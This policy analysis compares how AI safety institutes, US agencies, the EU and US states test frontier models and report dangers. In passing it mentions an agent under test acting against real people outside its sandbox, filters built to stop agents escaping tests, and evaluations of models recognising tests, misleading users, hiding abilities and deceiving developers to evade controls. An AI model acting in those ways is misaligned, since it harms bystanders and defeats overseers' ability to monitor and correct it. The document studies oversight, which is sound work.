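The British government set up AISI in November 2023. AISI has about 100 staff, some from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of public money, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has published results on all five categories of danger, although its published weapons work is on biology and chemistry.

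AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, who usually let it test a model before release and often switch off the filters against misuse. It doesn't approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, ministers, the security agencies or the public. As a state body, it can also build national security knowledge into its tests, an advantage it noted in 2024.

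For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with the companies and within government. It now publishes much more, but officials still tend to hear first. The prime minister received the results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, before a speech on AI on 30 November 2026, and the public received them the next day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. By then GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that solved the network, had been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, so officials may have known about the ability earlier. AISI can also publish quickly, as it did with its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out six days after Anthropic announced the model.

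AISI's access is less secure than its record suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

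In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as a reversal by the US. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Narayan, when asked whether it would last, said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is. AISI has no legal right to insist on testing a model, so a company or a foreign government can stop it.

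### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Commerce Department. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

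CAISI can also test in classified facilities, with specialists from other agencies. This could matter most for nuclear weapons, because companies can barely test their models for that risk on their own. But CAISI is small, and was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI's £360 million may cover a different period, but AISI is clearly better funded.

CAISI has also become less able to warn the public. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already made it take down the announcement of its three new agreements. CAISI kept testing internally, and in July it and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, so this is weak evidence that CAISI could have published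 an equally frank assessment of an American model.

The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October its partner Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have peaceful or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models got roughly 67% right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the test data private.

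### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order that led to CAISI's silence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

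The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, so if the public release comes weeks later, the government gets those extra weeks of notice. The draft order called for up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), but companies objected that this would slow them down.

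Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline at the start of August, but the government has not published it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that it consists of cybersecurity tests. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would therefore probably not qualify as a covered model. CAISI could test such a model only under its own agreements.

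The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already hold government contracts and don't depend on AI developers for money. An extra assessor would take up part of the 30-day window, but the centres could check the classified test in advance and leave the NSA to apply it.

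The order makes participation voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. But in June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

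In September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for safeguards against cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems. It also calls for outside audits, but the reports go to committees of the companies' own boards, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), so a worrying result need not reach the government. A new White House task force has 120 days to recommend a federal response and is reviewing how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

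### Other national institutes

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia also have institutes. Japan's institute has concentrated on guidance for testers, Singapore's has helped lead joint tests, and Canada's funds research. South Korea's is part of a government research institute. Australia's is the newest, and in May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with AISI.

These institutes can add expertise, particularly in languages and settings that American developers test less. But they have had little chance to give early warning about the most capable models. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released.

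The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 under a different name. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise on testing agents for fraud, cyberattack and leaks of sensitive information. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice, according to AISI. Common methods make it easier for one country to trust another's results, but the network isn't a system for issuing warnings. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a better template for a shared warning, because two governments agreed on a finding and published it within a week of Kimi K3's release.

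China's equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links universities and state-backed research bodies. One of these, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published tests of Chinese and foreign models that cover weapons, hacking and self-copying. British and American testing is voluntary, but Chinese regulators require a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of chatbot to the public. The assessment deals mainly with forbidden content. Chinese evaluators may be the first outsiders to see a dangerous open-weight model from a Chinese company, but they have no known duty to warn people abroad.

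| Tester | Access | Timing | Categories | Power over release | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Usually before release | All five | None | The developer and the UK government |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Before and after release | Mainly hacking, biology and chemistry | None of its own | The developer and US agencies |
| US framework led by the NSA | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Hacking | None under the order | US officials with clearance |
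| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia | Mostly voluntary | Often after release | Varies | None | Governments and other institutes |
| Chinese regulators and state-linked laboratories | Compulsory for many public services; otherwise mostly published models | Before public service, or after publication | Mainly content; some research on severe dangers | Regulators can block a service | Regulators |

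### What a tester can do in 30 days

Suppose a government tester receives a new model 30 days before its release. The tester spends two days connecting the model and checking that its tools work, and three days reviewing transcripts and writing up the findings. If the developer needs at least ten days to respond, at most 15 days remain for the tests. The times below are rough and assume that the tests already exist.

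| Test | Time needed | Possible in 15 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions and protocols in biology and chemistry | Hours to days | Yes |
| Expert probing for help with new weapons | Several weeks | Partly |
| Laboratory trial with beginners | About 8 months, including analysis | No |
| Hacking puzzles and existing simulated networks | Days to 2 weeks | Yes |
| Time horizon on long tasks | 1–2 weeks | Yes |
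| Copying itself and acquiring resources | 2–6 weeks | Partly |
| Effect on the pace of AI research | About 11 weeks inside the company | No |
| Recognising tests and misleading users | Days to 3 weeks | Mostly |
| Hiding an ability | Months, if ever | No |
| Persuasion tests with people | 3–8 weeks | No |

The tester could reach a sound judgement on hacking against undefended networks and on long tasks, and a partial one on weapons and deception. It would learn almost nothing about persuasion or the model's ability to speed up AI research. The tests it could finish are mostly ones the developer already does well, so in this example a month of testing serves more as an independent second opinion than as a way to fill gaps. The main exception is testing that depends on classified knowledge, if the tester has cleared specialists ready on the first day.

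Ten days may also be too short for the developer to respond. After its public warning, OpenAI took 27 days to strengthen its safeguards and release Astra. In the example, the tester reports on day 20, so a developer that needed another 27 days would have to delay its release by 17 days, which neither AISI nor CAISI could require.

Under the 90-day window in the draft US order, the same tester would have 75 days for tests. That would be enough for a persuasion study and thorough expert probing, and almost enough for an 11-week investigation inside the company, but still too short for a laboratory trial. Testers can save some time by building simulated networks and getting ethical approval for human studies before the model arrives.

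### AISI's two-month pause

Even a long testing window doesn't help if the tester can't run its tests. In August 2026, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an agent it was testing acted against real people outside the test. AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

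AISI had promised to make three changes before restarting those tests, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. Staff tightened the controls on internet access, which they must now justify rather than allow by default. They introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and reassessed the design of the tests and the systems they run on. AISI had also planned extra checks that the tests can be solved in the intended way. AISI describes this as the first phase of the work.

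The changes make testing safer but may make it less realistic. A criminal's agent can download tools and look up how a target works, so a test with little internet access could understate what the model would do for that criminal. AISI hopes that finer controls will let agents reach only what they need.

AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about a third during a two-month pause. Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI tested Astra before its release, so the pause did not stop all of AISI's work, but AISI had fewer ways to look for the most dangerous abilities.

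At about the same time, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models for several weeks after its own incidents. It announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It had built a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. For part of August, a leading developer and the best-funded government tester had suspended some of their most important hacking tests. Pausing was responsible after the incidents, but the larger problem is that so few organisations can do this work that no one could easily take over.

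### The European Union

The EU's AI Office relies less on companies' goodwill, because the AI Act imposes legal duties on those that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

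Officials can receive the two-week notice before training ends, well before anyone is harmed, but they learn from it only that a model is large. It would cover large models with no dangerous abilities and miss a small model adapted for persuasion.

The EU's voluntary code of practice adds more detail. A company that follows it gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and test results by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The company can sometimes take up to 15 business days longer if it provides an interim report. After a serious incident, it has to send a first report within:

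- two days, if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters;
- ten days, for a death;
- fifteen days, for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. Most of the incident reports therefore come after harm. A report of stolen parameters can come before the thief has used the model and may give defenders some warning.

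Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore test a model when it has reason to doubt the company's account. Its powers are weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, because most of the duties apply only when a company puts the model on the market.

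### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

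The law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Three of the four types of critical incident require actual harm: injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

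The remaining type gives a kind of early warning, because developers have to report it even if nobody has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the developer has to notice the deception and decide that it meets this standard, and a model that deceives well may prevent the developer from doing either.

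*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains why California's SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that can guide later rules. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, but delay leaves people exposed. The report argues that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that New York and Illinois have since created similar frameworks.

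New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California usually allows 15 days. The New York reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A shorter deadline helps only once the company has recognised the incident. If staff take three months to notice what a model did, New York would learn of it 12 days before California, but still about three months after it happened.

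| Receiver | Duty before harm | Duty after an incident | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Notice of a very large model within 2 weeks; risk report by market release under the code | First report within 2–15 days under the code | The AI Office |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summary of internal risks, normally every 3 months; report on some deception within 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority if there is imminent danger | The office or another authority; the public sees a separate report at release |
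| New York's new office, from 2027 | Published safety framework and report at release | 72 hours | The office; the public sees the published documents |

### What the laws would have required for Astra

None of these laws sets a short deadline for reporting a dangerous capability found in a test. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. That ability had harmed nobody, and finding it in a test would not by itself have counted as an incident under California law. OpenAI had to include the finding in its next summary of internal risks, due up to three months later on the normal schedule, and in the EU report due around the model's release on 3 September. It told the public within one day.

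The laws matter more when a company prefers to stay silent. Under their own rules, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can keep a dangerous internal model secret indefinitely. If a company has assessed the risks of using such a model internally, SB 53 requires it to report them within about three months on the normal schedule, but to the state's emergency office rather than the public.

Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring a report within, say, five days of a model reaching the developer's own alert threshold. Companies might respond by raising their thresholds, or by having none, as OpenAI does. A regulator could prevent this by defining a few alert thresholds itself, starting with hacking, where the tests are quickest and easiest to compare.

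### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Voluntary testing has worked better than its lack of legal force would suggest. Companies have handed over unreleased models with their filters off, and they have used the results. AISI's testers broke through the safeguards of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and reported the weaknesses to OpenAI so that it could fix them. Testers need a company's cooperation to get a model's best performance, and a company forced to give access could provide a poorly configured version and little advice.

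But a voluntary system is weakest when a warning would hurt the company most. The developer chooses whether to take part, and a tester that needs access to the next model has a reason not to annoy the developer. Small developers and those outside the system may never be tested. The loss of Mythos 5.1 showed that a friendly relationship with a company doesn't protect a foreign tester from that company's government.

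If American officials can restrict a model after seeing it, without published criteria, developers have less reason to show them a dangerous one early. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the process as "opaque, almost vibes-based" and criticised the government for not having hired the necessary experts. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need an existing legal power or a new act of Congress.

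The best arrangement would probably make access compulsory for a small number of the most capable models and set out in advance what happens after each kind of result. Cooperating could lead to a delay, but a company would know that it couldn't avoid one by refusing. The tester would still need people as skilled as AISI's, because a legal right to inspect a model is of little use if the staff can't get it to perform at its best.

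### Secret or public warnings

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. Details of a biological test can help an attacker, and announcing a software flaw before it is fixed puts everyone who uses that software at risk.

But secrecy delays everyone else's response. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge organisations to make sure they could isolate and recover compromised systems. Hospitals and companies can't act on a result that only the NSA has seen, unless officials pass on the warning. Outside experts also can't correct errors in a secret assessment. And the NSA has a conflict of interest, since it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers and may sometimes want a flaw left unrepaired.

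A tester can tell the developer and the relevant security agency immediately, give companies time to repair specific flaws, and then publish the category of danger and its confidence in the finding without the details of the test. AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows that six days can be enough for this. The delay for hacking findings should normally be no more than a few weeks, because millions of organisations have to protect themselves. Far fewer people can act on the details of biological findings, so officials can reasonably keep those details secret for much longer, but they could still announce that a model had crossed a threshold.
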